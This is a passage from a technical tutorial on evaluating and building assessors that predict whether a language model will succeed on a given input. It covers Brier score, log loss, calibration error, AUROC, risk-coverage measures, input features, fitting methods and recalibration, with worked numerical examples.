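Rank correlation tests only the order of the converted predictions, so it can miss errors in their size. Suppose the absolute error is equally likely to be 1 or 3. An assessor trained on it should predict 2, which converts to a squared error of 4, but the average squared error is 5. An operator who needs the size of the error would have to correct the converted predictions against held-out records. There is little choice of measure with right-or-wrong labels, because any transformation of two values still leaves only two values.

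## Scoring the predictions

There are several ways to score an assessor's predictions on held-out records, and they can disagree about which assessor is better. These ten invented records are enough to work through all of them by hand:

| Instance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of success | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
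| Outcome (1 = success) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The subject model succeeded six times out of ten. The assessor made two bad predictions. It gave a 0.8 probability of success to instance 4, which the model failed, and 0.3 to instance 8, which the model got right.

### The Brier score and log loss

Brier proposed his score in 1950 for weather forecasts. For n records with predictions p and outcomes y, it is:

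Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Instance 1 contributes 0.05² = 0.0025, and instance 4 contributes 0.8² = 0.64. The ten squares add up to 1.625, so the Brier score is 0.1625. The two bad predictions account for 70% of it. A predictor that always gave the mean success rate, 0.6, would score 0.24.

Log loss uses the probability that the assessor gave to what actually happened, and averages the negative logarithms:

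Log loss = −(1/n) Σ (yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ))

On instance 1, the assessor gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.95, so the log loss is 0.05. On instance 4, the system failed, but the assessor gave failure a probability of only 0.2, so the log loss is 1.61. The average log loss is 0.484, compared with 0.673 for always predicting 0.6.

Both scores are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting their true belief (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). The expected Brier score given earlier, p(1−p) + (q−p)², is lowest when the report q equals the true chance p. The derivative of the expected log loss with respect to q is (q−p)/(q(1−q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected log loss is also lowest at q = p.

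Some reasonable-looking scores don't have this property. Suppose an evaluator used the absolute difference between prediction and outcome, and the true chance of success was 0.7. Reporting 0.7 would give an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 1 would give only 0.3. An assessor trained on this measure would learn to report 0 or 1 every time, so its user couldn't tell a 70% chance from a 99% chance.

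Another simple option is to count how often the prediction falls on the correct side of 0.5, which the example assessor does eight times out of ten. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) classifies this measure as proper but not strictly proper. No prediction has a better expected score than the true probability, but others can tie with it, since predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same credit.

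The Brier score and log loss differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier penalty for one record can't exceed 1, but log loss has no upper limit, so a single failure on an instance that the assessor gave a success probability of 1 makes the average infinite.

Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Schervish that helps in choosing between the Brier score and log loss. Suppose that many operators rely on the assessor, and each uses the system only if its predicted chance of success is above their own cut-off t. A proper score is equivalent to a weighted average of these operators' losses. The Brier score weights all cut-offs equally, while log loss weights them by 1/(t(1−t)), which is 4 at a cut-off of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99. Log loss is therefore more relevant for someone who can tolerate only very rare failures. However, a few wrong labels distort it more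 easily, because when the grader marks a correct answer as wrong, an assessor that rightly predicted success appears to have made a confident mistake.

### Splitting the Brier score

A poor Brier score can mean that the probabilities are wrong, or that they are right but don't separate successes from failures well. In 1973, Murphy published a decomposition of the score that distinguishes these two problems. It was the first such decomposition of any score, according to *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023).

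The method groups together all records with the same prediction. Let wₖ be the share of records in group k, pₖ the prediction they have in common, and qₖ the share that were successes. As *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows in a few lines of algebra,

Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² + Σ wₖqₖ(1 − qₖ)

The first sum measures calibration, and is zero if every prediction matches the success rate in its group. The second measures refinement, and is zero if every group contains only successes or only failures. Lower is better for both.

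In the example every prediction is different, so each group has one record and qₖ is always 0 or 1. The refinement term is then zero, and the whole score counts as calibration error. The split is useful only when groups contain several records. If the assessor had given the first six instances their average prediction, 0.8, and the last four theirs, 0.25, the success rates in the two groups would be 5/6 and 1/4. The calibration term would be 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.833)², or about 0.0007, and the refinement term would be 0.6 × 0.139 + 0.4 × 0.1875, or about 0.158, for a total of 0.159. Almost all of the score would then come from the mixture of successes and failures within each group.

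The refinement term can itself be split, which gives the more common version of the formula:

Brier = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is ȳ(1 − ȳ), where ȳ is the overall success rate. It depends only on the subject model's results and is 0.24 in the example, the same as the score for always predicting ȳ. Resolution is Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)², the weighted average of the squared differences between the groups' success rates and the overall rate. Higher resolution is better, and in the example it is 0.082.

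Grouping the predictions changed the score slightly, from 0.1625 to 0.159, and different groups would have given a different split. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this choice with a method called CORP, which forms the groups from the data. It goes through the records in order of prediction and merges neighbours wherever the success rate would otherwise fall as the prediction rises. In the example, the success at 0.3 comes just before the failure at 0.4, so they merge into a group with a success rate of 1/2. The instances at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 merge into a group with a rate of 2/3. The two lowest predictions become 0, and the three highest become 1.

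The adjusted predictions have a Brier score of 0.1167. Miscalibration is the amount by which the adjustment lowered the score, 0.1625 − 0.1167 = 0.0458. Discrimination is the difference between the constant prediction's score and the adjusted predictions' score, 0.24 − 0.1167 = 0.1233. The same method works for log loss and any other proper score.

But the adjustment is fitted to the same outcomes it is then scored on. With ten records, it gives five of them a probability of 0 or 1, so it overstates both miscalibration and discrimination. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026), which applies CORP to language models, warns that the fit can be optimistic on limited samples. It also compares the terms only within a dataset, because the uncertainty term differs between datasets.

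### Expected calibration error

The most popular measure of calibration in machine learning is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, usually of equal width, and compares the average prediction p̄ with the success rate ȳ in each bin b:

ECE = Σ w_b |ȳ_b − p̄_b|

On the ten records, the ECE is 0.02 with two bins, 0.06 with three, 0.18 with four, and 0.32 when the bins are so narrow that each prediction has its own. An evaluator could therefore make the same predictions look well or badly calibrated by choosing different bins.

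With wide bins, errors in opposite directions cancel out. If there are only two bins, the last four predictions show no error, because they average 0.25 and one of the four instances was a success. With narrow bins, each success rate comes from a few records, so chance variation looks like miscalibration. For the same reason, ECE falls as the test set grows, even if the quality of the calibration stays the same, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists among its disadvantages. An assessor tested on 10,000 records can therefore look better calibrated than an equally good one tested on 500.

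Calibration plots are just as sensitive to the choice of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the same rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins, and the three plots looked drastically different.

Always predicting the mean, which *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) describes as perfectly calibrated, also gets a perfect ECE of zero.

Small improvements to such a constant prediction can make the ECE much worse, as in this example adapted from *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022). Suppose a model always fails on one kind of question and always succeeds on another, and the two are equally common. An assessor that predicts 0.5 for everything has an ECE of 0. If it instead predicts 0.499 for the first kind and 0.501 for the second, it ranks every success above every failure, but its ECE jumps to 0.499. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) shows that when predictions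 are binned, the measured error can change erratically with the number of bins. An odd number puts both predictions in the middle bin and gives an error near 0, while an even number puts a boundary between them and gives an error near 0.5.

Replacing fixed bins with a method like CORP removes the arbitrary choice of bins, but it doesn't settle every close comparison. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) compared two tree-based classifiers on 14 labels. Their average calibration terms were 0.0039 and 0.0040 with ten bins, but 0.0067 and 0.0063 with the CORP-style adjustment, which reversed their order. The paper draws no conclusion about which was better calibrated, and its larger findings held under both methods. It is probably best to treat a small difference in any calibration measure as a tie.

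### AUROC

The AUROC for the example comes from comparing each of the six successes with each of the four failures, 24 pairs in all. The successes at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85 rank above all four failures. Those at 0.7 and 0.6 rank above three, and the one at 0.3 ranks above two. That makes 20 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

This looks impressive, but an assessor that ranked the ten instances at random would do at least as well about 6% of the time.

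AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. If the assessor halved all of them, so that 0.95 became 0.475, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the Brier score would rise to 0.276, which is worse than always predicting the mean. An operator who accepted only inputs with a predicted chance of success above 0.5 would reject every input.

Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than poor ranking. A builder can use a few hundred held-out records to fit a correction that raises or lowers the predictions without changing their order. Such a correction can't improve the ranking, so when two assessors can both be recalibrated, the one with the higher AUROC is often the better starting point.

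### Comparing assessors of different models

Raw Brier scores make assessors look better than they are when the model being assessed nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, as the Google model's results showed. For a model that succeeds 95% of the time, an assessor that always predicts 0.95 scores 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, compared with 0.1625 in the example.

A skill score corrects for this by measuring improvement over a reference prediction, usually the mean:

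Skill = 1 − Brier / Brier of the reference

The example assessor's skill is 1 − 0.1625/0.24 = 0.32. A perfect assessor has a skill of 1, the reference has a skill of 0, and an assessor that does worse than the reference has negative skill. An assessor for the 95% model would need a Brier score of about 0.032 to have the same skill as the example.

Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. The reference score depends on the outcomes, so dividing by it changes the weight of each mistake and can reward predictions that differ slightly from the forecaster's actual estimates. They also report Murphy's finding that the gain from such predictions becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Assessors' test sets usually have thousands of records, so the problem is small. An evaluator can avoid it by taking the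 mean rate c from the training records and dividing by c(1 − c), which the test outcomes can't affect.

Winkler proposed an alternative in 1994, which Pacchiardi and colleagues adopted for PredictaBoard. It compares each prediction a with the constant prediction c:

- after a success, the score is ((1 − c)² − (1 − a)²) / d
- after a failure, the score is (c² − a²) / d

The divisor d is c² if a is no higher than c, and (1 − c)² if a is higher. This is the largest improvement on c possible for a prediction on the same side of c as a. The score is (0.16 − 0.0025)/0.16 = 0.98 for instance 1 and (0.36 − 0.64)/0.16 = −1.75 for instance 4. The average over the ten records is 0.30. As before, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the mean.

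*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) cites Winkler's proof that the score stays strictly proper for any constant c. The proof assumes that c is fixed beforehand, so it is safer to take c from the training records here too.

*Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) recounts a test of these corrections on weather forecasts. The correlation with the long-run frequency of the weather being forecast was 0.87 for the Brier score, 0.76 for the ordinary skill score and 0.44 for Winkler's score, so even Winkler's score was affected by the base rate. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) argues that there is no fair way to compare scores from different sets of events with different frequencies. The safest comparison is between two assessors of the same model on the same records.

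### Accepting some inputs and rejecting others

An operator who plans to reject risky inputs needs to know how many the system can still take, and how often it will fail on them. *Coverage* is the share of instances that the operator accepts. *Selective risk* is the error rate among them. If the operator accepts every instance with a prediction of at least t,

Selective risk = failures accepted / instances accepted

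Lowering t in the example brings in the instances one at a time, from left to right:

| Coverage | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures accepted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Selective risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 29% | 25% | 33% | 40% |

Plotting the bottom row against the top one gives the risk-coverage curve. The accuracy-rejection curve presents the same information with both axes reversed, plotting accuracy on the accepted instances (100% minus the selective risk) against the share rejected. In the example, accuracy starts at 60% with nothing rejected and reaches 83% with four instances rejected. By convention, it is 100% when everything is rejected.

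The predictably valid region (PVR) is the largest coverage at which the selective risk stays within the operator's tolerance. At a tolerance of 20%, the PVR is 60%, because accepting six instances gives one failure and accepting seven or more always exceeds the tolerance. At a tolerance of 10%, the PVR is 30%. The PredictaBoard project page labels these regions by minimum accuracy instead, so a tolerance of 20% gives the "0.8 PVR".

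The risk can fall as coverage grows. It is 25% when the operator accepts four instances, over the 20% limit, but 17% when the operator accepts six. With real data, some of these dips are due to chance, and the largest coverage that meets the limit on a test set tends to fall on one of them. An operator who wants the limit to hold on new inputs should choose the threshold on separate records, preferably with a method that gives a statistical guarantee.

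The tolerance also applies to the accepted instances as a group. At 20%, the region includes an instance with a predicted chance of 0.6, because instances with higher chances offset it. Someone who wants every accepted input to have at least an 80% chance of success would need a cut-off of 0.8, which accepts four instances here. That cut-off requires well-calibrated predictions, whereas the predictably valid region depends only on how the predictions rank the instances.

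Finally, the region depends on both the model and the assessor. A model that is right 96% of the time has a region of 100% at a tolerance of 5%, however poor its assessor is.

### The areas under the curves

Measuring the predictably valid region requires choosing a tolerance, and Pacchiardi and colleagues found that the best pair of model and assessor can change with that choice. Researchers who want a single number often average selective risk over all levels of coverage instead. The average of the ten selective risks in the example is 0.189, which approximates the area under the risk-coverage curve. The corresponding estimate for the area under the accuracy-rejection curve is 0.811.

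In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that both areas give too much weight to failures at the top of the ranking. A failure in first place raises the selective risk at every level of coverage, most of all when few other instances have been accepted. With 1,000 instances, a failure in first place adds about eleven times as much to the area as one in the middle.

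As a result, an assessor with a worse ranking can have a better area. Suppose again that the model succeeds on six of ten instances. Assessor A ranks one failure first, then all six successes, then the other three failures. Assessor B ranks three successes first, then all four failures, then the other three successes. A has an AUROC of 0.75, while B has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing. But the average selective risk is 0.358 for A and 0.307 for B, so B has the better area.

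Traub and colleagues found a real case of this in two methods for rejecting uncertain image classifications. One method had the better classifier and the better ranking but the worse area. Four of its 446 failures accounted for most of the harm to its area, and many of the images on which the two methods failed with the highest confidence were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. The areas may therefore exaggerate the effect of labelling errors.

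They propose dividing the accepted failures by the total number of instances, including the rejected ones. They call this the generalised risk. In the example it rises from 0 to 0.4 as coverage grows, and the area under it is

(1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

where acc is the model's accuracy. That gives 0.167 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.12. The number has a fairly direct meaning. If the operator sets the cut-off at the prediction for one randomly chosen instance, there is a 12% chance that another randomly chosen instance gets accepted and fails. On this measure A scores 0.14 and B scores 0.20, so A is better. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 methods on six image datasets, switching from the old area to the new one changed the top three on five of them.

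The old area ranks B above A, which is still right for some operators. An operator with a tolerance of 10% could accept three instances under B and none under A. At 20%, they could accept three under B and seven under A. Every area measure averages over tolerances, most of which a given operator would never consider, so the predictably valid region is the better measure for anyone who knows their tolerance.

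Another problem is that all these areas depend heavily on the model's accuracy. If the assessor ranks at random, the expected area under the accuracy-rejection curve is simply the accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy and a random assessor would therefore get about 0.9, well above the example's 0.811. Some researchers subtract the area that a perfect ranking would produce, but Traub and colleagues note that the result still varies with accuracy. With the generalised risk, the subtraction leaves (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc), in which ranking quality and accuracy are at least separate factors.

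### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what someone wants to do with the predictions.

| Practical question | Measure | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How good are the probabilities overall? | Brier score or log loss | 0.1625 or 0.484 |
| Do predictions of 80% come true 80% of the time? | Calibration part of the Brier score | 0.046 with CORP |
| Which of these inputs is the model likelier to get right? | AUROC | 0.83 |
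| How much does the assessor add, given the model's accuracy? | Skill score or Winkler's score | 0.32 or 0.30 |
| How many inputs can the system take at a fixed error rate? | Predictably valid region | 60% at 20%, 30% at 10% |
| How good are model and assessor together if the tolerance is undecided? | Area under the generalised risk curve | 0.12 |

Most reports on an assessor should include at least the Brier score and AUROC, because an assessor can do well on either one and badly on the other.

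### Baselines

These numbers are hard to interpret without a simple predictor to compare them with. At minimum, the comparison should include a predictor that gives every input the model's mean success rate in the training records. If the records cover several models, each model should have its own mean.

A harder baseline to beat predicts each task's mean success rate for every instance of that task. Suppose the first six instances in the example are factual questions, on which the model's success rate is 5/6, and the last four are calculations, on which it is 1/4. The baseline would get a Brier score of 0.158, slightly better than the assessor's 0.1625, and an AUROC of 0.79, below the assessor's 0.83. This comparison slightly favours the baseline, because its rates come from the same ten records. Nearly all of the assessor's apparent skill at predicting single instances could therefore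 come from distinguishing the two tasks.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in systems that monitor a software agent and try to predict whether it will fail. In one example, an agent attempted two coding problems ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scored each attempt by its problem's failure rate had an AUROC of 0.9 over the 20 attempts, but 0.5 within either problem. In the full datasets, over 99.93% of the pairs used to compute the AUROC consisted of attempts at different problems or by different models. A predictor that used only the failure rates had an AUROC as high as 0.945.

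An assessor makes its prediction before any attempt, so it can't distinguish between attempts at the same instance, but it should be able to distinguish between instances of the same task. Reporting AUROC separately for each task shows whether it does. In the example, the assessor correctly ranks five of the eight pairs within the two tasks (0.63).

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, show how much the choice of baseline can matter. They predicted the scores of four language models on 6,550 questions about long documents, drawn from 17 tasks. Their full predictor used the task, the model, the document's length and three new measures of how the evidence was arranged in it. It reduced log loss by 6.4% compared with always predicting the mean. A predictor that used only the task reduced it by 4.5%, and one that used the task, model and length reduced it by 5.8%. Adding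 the three new measures to that last predictor reduced its loss by only 0.6%.

Input length is worth testing because it is easy to compute and an assessor can easily learn to rely on it. On its own, length reduced log loss by only 0.6% in Qin and colleagues' data, but those documents all had 32,000 to 256,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Length could predict more where inputs range from one line to many pages. Pacchiardi and colleagues examined the worst mistakes of an assessor for GPT-4o. The five questions GPT-4o got wrong despite the highest predicted probabilities of success were short, while the five it got right despite the lowest were very long. Ten cases can't prove much, but we would expect this pattern if the assessor had partly learned to treat long questions as hard.

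A signal can also predict success only because it tracks length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counted words like "maybe" and "wait" in one model's solutions to mathematics problems. The count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81, but controlling for the solution's length reduced this to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. An assessor has access to the length of the question but not of the solution. A builder can fit a predictor on question length alone, then add the assessor's other inputs and report how much the score improves.

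## Choosing the inputs and fitting the predictor

Question length is among the easiest inputs for an assessor to compute. Richer inputs take more computation, and the builder has to find out whether they improve the predictions enough to justify it. The builder also needs a method for turning the inputs into a probability of success.

### Turning a prompt into numbers

Hand-made features are properties that a short program can check, such as whether a prompt contains digits or how many answer options it offers. Computing them usually takes less than a millisecond, and each one is easy to interpret. But they capture only what their designer thought of. For example, a program that checks for digits and slashes gets the same result for "Get the month from 03/04/21" and "Get the month from 13/04/21", although the month is ambiguous only in the first. A yes-or-no feature for digits also can't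 distinguish a two-digit multiplication from a twelve-digit one.

Word counts can serve as inputs without anyone designing features by hand. The builder makes a column for each word in the training prompts and records how often each prompt uses it, usually giving less weight to words that appear in many prompts. An assessor can then learn, for example, that the subject model often fails on prompts containing "integral". Counting takes very little compute, but it ignores word order, so "Is Ann taller than Bob?" and "Is Bob taller than Ann?" get the same numbers. Words that never appeared in the training prompts also have no column.

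An embedding represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Older methods such as Word2Vec and GloVe assign one list to each word, and the builder averages the lists of the words in the prompt. An assessor can then treat "attorney" much like "lawyer" even if only one of them appeared in its records, but the average still ignores word order.

Newer embedding models process the whole prompt at once, so word order can affect the result. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large returns 3,072 numbers per prompt. Each prediction requires running an extra model or calling an outside service, though this usually costs far less than a long answer from the subject model. Embeddings can miss large differences in difficulty between questions with similar meanings. Two multiplication problems that differ only in their number of digits may have nearly the same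 embedding, even if the subject model always solves one and never the other.

Fine-tuning a language model takes the most computation of these options. The builder continues training an existing model on the evaluation records so that it outputs a probability of success for each prompt. The model can use any pattern in the text, including word order and the exact digits. Training usually needs specialised hardware. Each prediction needs only one pass through the whole model, because the assessor doesn't write an answer, so it can take much less computation than running a subject model that writes thousands of words of reasoning. The main risk is that a model with billions of adjustable parameters can memorise a few thousand records and become overconfident. It is also hard to tell which properties of the text the predictions depend on.

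### Comparisons of input types

In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo compared four kinds of input: word counts, averaged Word2Vec vectors, averaged FastText vectors (similar, but using parts of words) and OpenAI's embeddings. Some of their records came from HELM-Lite, a smaller version of HELM. They collected the rest by running 14 OpenAI models, up to a GPT-4 version from early 2024, on 37,529 questions from 22 reasoning datasets.

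OpenAI's embeddings generally gave the highest AUROC when the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. When whole datasets were missing from training, the results were mixed, and OpenAI's embeddings often did worse than simpler inputs such as Word2Vec. This may be because a detailed embedding makes it easy for the assessor to recognise which dataset a question came from, which helps only if it was trained on records from that dataset.

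The same experiments suggest two ways to save money. One is to keep only the first 1,024 of the 3,072 numbers, since the AUROC stopped improving after that. The other is to train on fewer questions. Assessors trained on 3,000 questions usually did almost as well as those trained on the full set of about 20,000. The main exception was when the test questions were arithmetic and the training questions were not. The difference was larger then, and sometimes the smaller set did better. If each run of the subject model cost ten cents, 3,000 records would cost $300 instead of about $2,000.

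*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2026) compares three kinds of assessor for each of 15 language models, including newer ones such as OpenAI's o1. One assessor uses ratings of each question's demands, another uses averaged GloVe vectors, and the third is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. The assessor that used demand ratings predicted best, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. The other two were noticeably worse calibrated, even on familiar benchmarks.

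The fine-tuned model's problem was probably overconfidence, judging by its predictions for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It put the chance of success at 90% or more for 1,170 of the 16,108 questions, compared with 92 for the assessor with demand ratings and one for the assessor with GloVe vectors. Its average prediction was still close to GPT-3.5 Turbo's actual success rate of 41%, so it probably made too many predictions near 0 as well as near 1.

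*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* describes work by Schellaert and colleagues, who accurately predicted language models' performance across more than 100 BIG-bench tasks. Their predictions were better than the models' own confidence scores and held up across different model sizes. But the paper also lists this work among the evidence that assessors extrapolate poorly to unfamiliar material. Because the data covered so many tasks, some of the accuracy could have come from telling easy tasks from hard ones.

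A builder can also skip training a predictor and ask a leading language model for a forecast. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested this on whole-benchmark scores. Given only a written description of the dataset and test setup, GPT-5 missed the actual score by 14.6 points out of 100 on average. That was substantially better than a predictor that used text embeddings, but still a large error for an average score. The result also doesn't show how well GPT-5 would predict success on single questions.

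### Three ways to fit the predictor

Logistic regression is the simplest of the common methods. It adds up weighted inputs to get the log-odds of success:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of success and the x's are the inputs. The fitting program chooses b and the weights w to minimise log loss. When the inputs include thousands of embedding numbers, the builder usually adds a penalty for large weights to keep the program from fitting noise. The fitted predictor runs in microseconds and can work well with few records.

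When a generic assessor adds up its inputs, some describing the subject model and others the question, switching to another model changes the log-odds of success on every question by the same amount. The assessor can predict that one model is better than another overall, but it has to rank the questions in the same order for both. It can't represent one model that is good at law and bad at arithmetic and another with the opposite strengths. The builder can avoid this by adding products of model features and question features, which some of the logistic regressions in *100 instances is all you need* include.

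A random forest finds such combinations without the builder specifying them. It contains many decision trees, each of which sorts records by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the prompt contains a digit and whether the subject model has more than a billion parameters. A tree's prediction is the share of successes among the training records with the same answers to its tests. Each tree trains on a random sample of the records and selects each test using only a random subset of the inputs, and the forest averages the trees' predictions.

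Random forests are quick to run and usually work without much tuning. They tend to be less suited to embeddings, because any single number in an embedding carries little information. They also don't extend trends beyond the range of their training data. If a model's success rate falls steadily as multiplications grow from two digits to eight, and the records stop there, a forest will predict about the same success rate for twelve digits as for eight.

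Boosting fits trees in sequence, each to the errors of the earlier ones. Boosted trees are often the most accurate of the three methods on tables of mixed features, but they need more careful tuning, because too many trees will overfit the records. They don't extend trends beyond the range of the records either.

*100 instances is all you need* compared boosted trees with logistic regression as generic assessors. On held-out models and questions, boosted trees did better in all five ways of dividing the reasoning datasets. On HELM-Lite, which had only about 2,400 training questions, logistic regression did better in three of four comparisons. This fits the expectation that simpler methods need less data, but nine comparisons are too few to establish it.

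### An early assessor for language models

In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou and colleagues got useful predictions from about the easiest inputs to obtain. They believed it was the first study of assessors for language tasks. Their records covered 119 data-cleaning tasks involving dates, emails, free text, names, phone numbers, times and units. The subject models were four versions of GPT-3, with up to ten worked examples in the prompt, and 22 models from Google's BIG-G family, with up to three.

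Each piece of text had 54 yes-or-no features, such as whether it contained an at sign or started with a digit. The question was one piece, and the input and output of each worked example were separate pieces, so a prompt with two examples had 5 × 54 = 270 features. The assessor, a random forest of 100 trees with about 20,000 nodes each, also received facts about the subject model, such as its number of parameters. One prediction took roughly 1,400 comparisons, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run GPT-3.

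On the GPT-3 results, the assessor had an AUROC of 0.916 and a Brier score of 0.135. GPT-3's own probabilities did slightly better, at 0.929 and 0.110, but they required running GPT-3. The AUROC gap grew with model size, from 0.007 for the smallest version to 0.027 for the largest. The larger versions' own probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the assessor did about equally well on the three largest. On the BIG-G results, the assessor's AUROC was 0.894 for one group of models and 0.884 for the other.

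Some of this accuracy came from easy distinctions. When Zhou and colleagues removed the model's identity and size from the inputs, the AUROC over all the records fell from about 0.91 to 0.87. The number of worked examples probably helped too. Each GPT-3 version's accuracy varied widely with that number (the standard deviation was 23 to 25 percentage points), and the forest could infer the number from how many features were present. Zhou and colleagues also divided the records by question, not by task, so the assessor could learn which tasks were hard.

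To test rejection, they turned away every GPT-3 input with a predicted chance of success below 1%:

| | GPT-3 wrong | GPT-3 right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 5,114 | 226 | 5,340 |
| Accepted | 6,004 | 13,481 | 19,485 |
| Total | 11,118 | 13,707 | 24,825 |

(These cells add up to 24,825, but the paper's text gives the number of test instances as 24,604. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.)

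Rejection saved 5,340 runs, about 22% of the total. It removed 46% of the failures and lost only 226 correct answers, so it was a good way to save computing. It did much less to improve reliability. GPT-3 was wrong on 45% of the inputs without rejection, and it was still wrong on 6,004 of the 19,485 accepted inputs, or 31%. A 1% cut-off removes only inputs that look almost certain to fail, so an operator who wanted reliable answers would have needed a much higher cut-off.

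The table also shows that the assessor's probabilities were too low for the rejected inputs. It gave each one less than a 1% chance of success, but GPT-3 got 4.2% of them right.

### Correcting the probabilities

Calibration accounted for most of the assessor's disadvantage. Its Brier score was 0.025 higher than that of GPT-3's own probabilities, with 0.019 of the difference due to calibration error and 0.006 to refinement. Removing all of the assessor's calibration error would have lowered its score to 0.111, about the same as GPT-3's uncorrected 0.110. Zhou and colleagues suggested correcting the assessor's calibration but left this for future work.

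The two standard methods are Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Both use held-out records to learn how predictions should translate into success rates. Platt scaling, in the form that suits probabilities, is a logistic regression with the original prediction's log-odds as its only input:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

A value of a below 1 pulls overconfident predictions towards the middle, and b moves all predictions up or down. Isotonic regression corrects the predictions without assuming a formula, using the same merging procedure as CORP.

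Suppose an assessor has made only four different predictions, each on 100 held-out records:

| Original prediction | Successes out of 100 | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 52 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 48 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The assessor is overconfident at both ends. Platt scaling fits a = 0.47 and b = 0, which lowers the Brier score on these records from 0.237 to 0.221. Isotonic regression lowers it to 0.219. It merges the two middle groups because the one with the higher prediction had fewer successes.

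That difference of four successes could easily be chance, in which case isotonic regression has removed a real distinction between 0.4 and 0.6. The methods also differ on predictions outside the range of the held-out records. If the assessor later predicts 0.95, Platt scaling changes it to 0.80, while isotonic regression usually repeats its highest value, 0.75. Platt scaling is generally safer with a few hundred records, but with several thousand, isotonic regression can correct errors that don't fit Platt's formula.

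The correction needs to be fitted to records that are used for neither training nor testing. An assessor's predictions are better on its training records than on new ones, so a correction fitted to the training records would be too weak. Fitting it to the test records would inflate the final score.

A generic assessor may also need a separate correction for each subject model. In *Reject Before You Run*, the calibration error was 0.012 across all the models in one BIG-G group, but between 0.044 and 0.064 for each of the group's seven largest models. Predictions that were too high for some models could have offset predictions that were too low for others when the models were combined. Some of the difference is probably noise, since each BIG-G model had only about 600 test records.

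### Testing for more than benchmark identity

None of these corrections shows whether an assessor can tell apart questions from the same benchmark. One way to test this is to compare the assessor with a baseline that predicts each benchmark's mean success rate.

The builder can also shuffle the outcomes within each benchmark and train a second assessor on the shuffled records. Shuffling preserves each benchmark's success rate but removes any link between outcomes and particular questions. The builder then tests both assessors on the same unshuffled test records. If the original assessor has an AUROC of 0.83 and the second has 0.81, information about individual questions has added only about 0.02. Repeating the shuffle several times shows how much of that difference could be due to chance.

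A harder test is to leave whole benchmarks out of training. *100 instances is all you need* did this with groups of datasets, such as those on arithmetic or causal reasoning. The AUROC generally fell, and in some cases even specific assessors did poorly. A low score may mean that the assessor only learned to recognise benchmarks, or that it learned real patterns that don't apply to the new ones. The shuffling test helps distinguish the two. Here too, it is best to compute the AUROC separately for each benchmark.

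An assessor that passes these tests may still depend on a question's format more than its content. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* found that three ratings were enough for fairly good predictions: how unusual a question is, how much work it involves, and how hard its answer is to guess. An operator can still use such predictions, because a model is more likely to get a multiple-choice question right by luck than an open-ended one. They will be less useful if the benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice and the operator's users ask open-ended questions.

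## Predicting from rated task demands: the ADeLe method

An embedding lets an assessor compare a new question with the questions in its records. Demand ratings instead describe what answering a question requires, such as knowledge of chemistry or careful logical reasoning. Questions from unrelated benchmarks can have the same demands, so an assessor trained on these ratings might make better predictions about unfamiliar questions.

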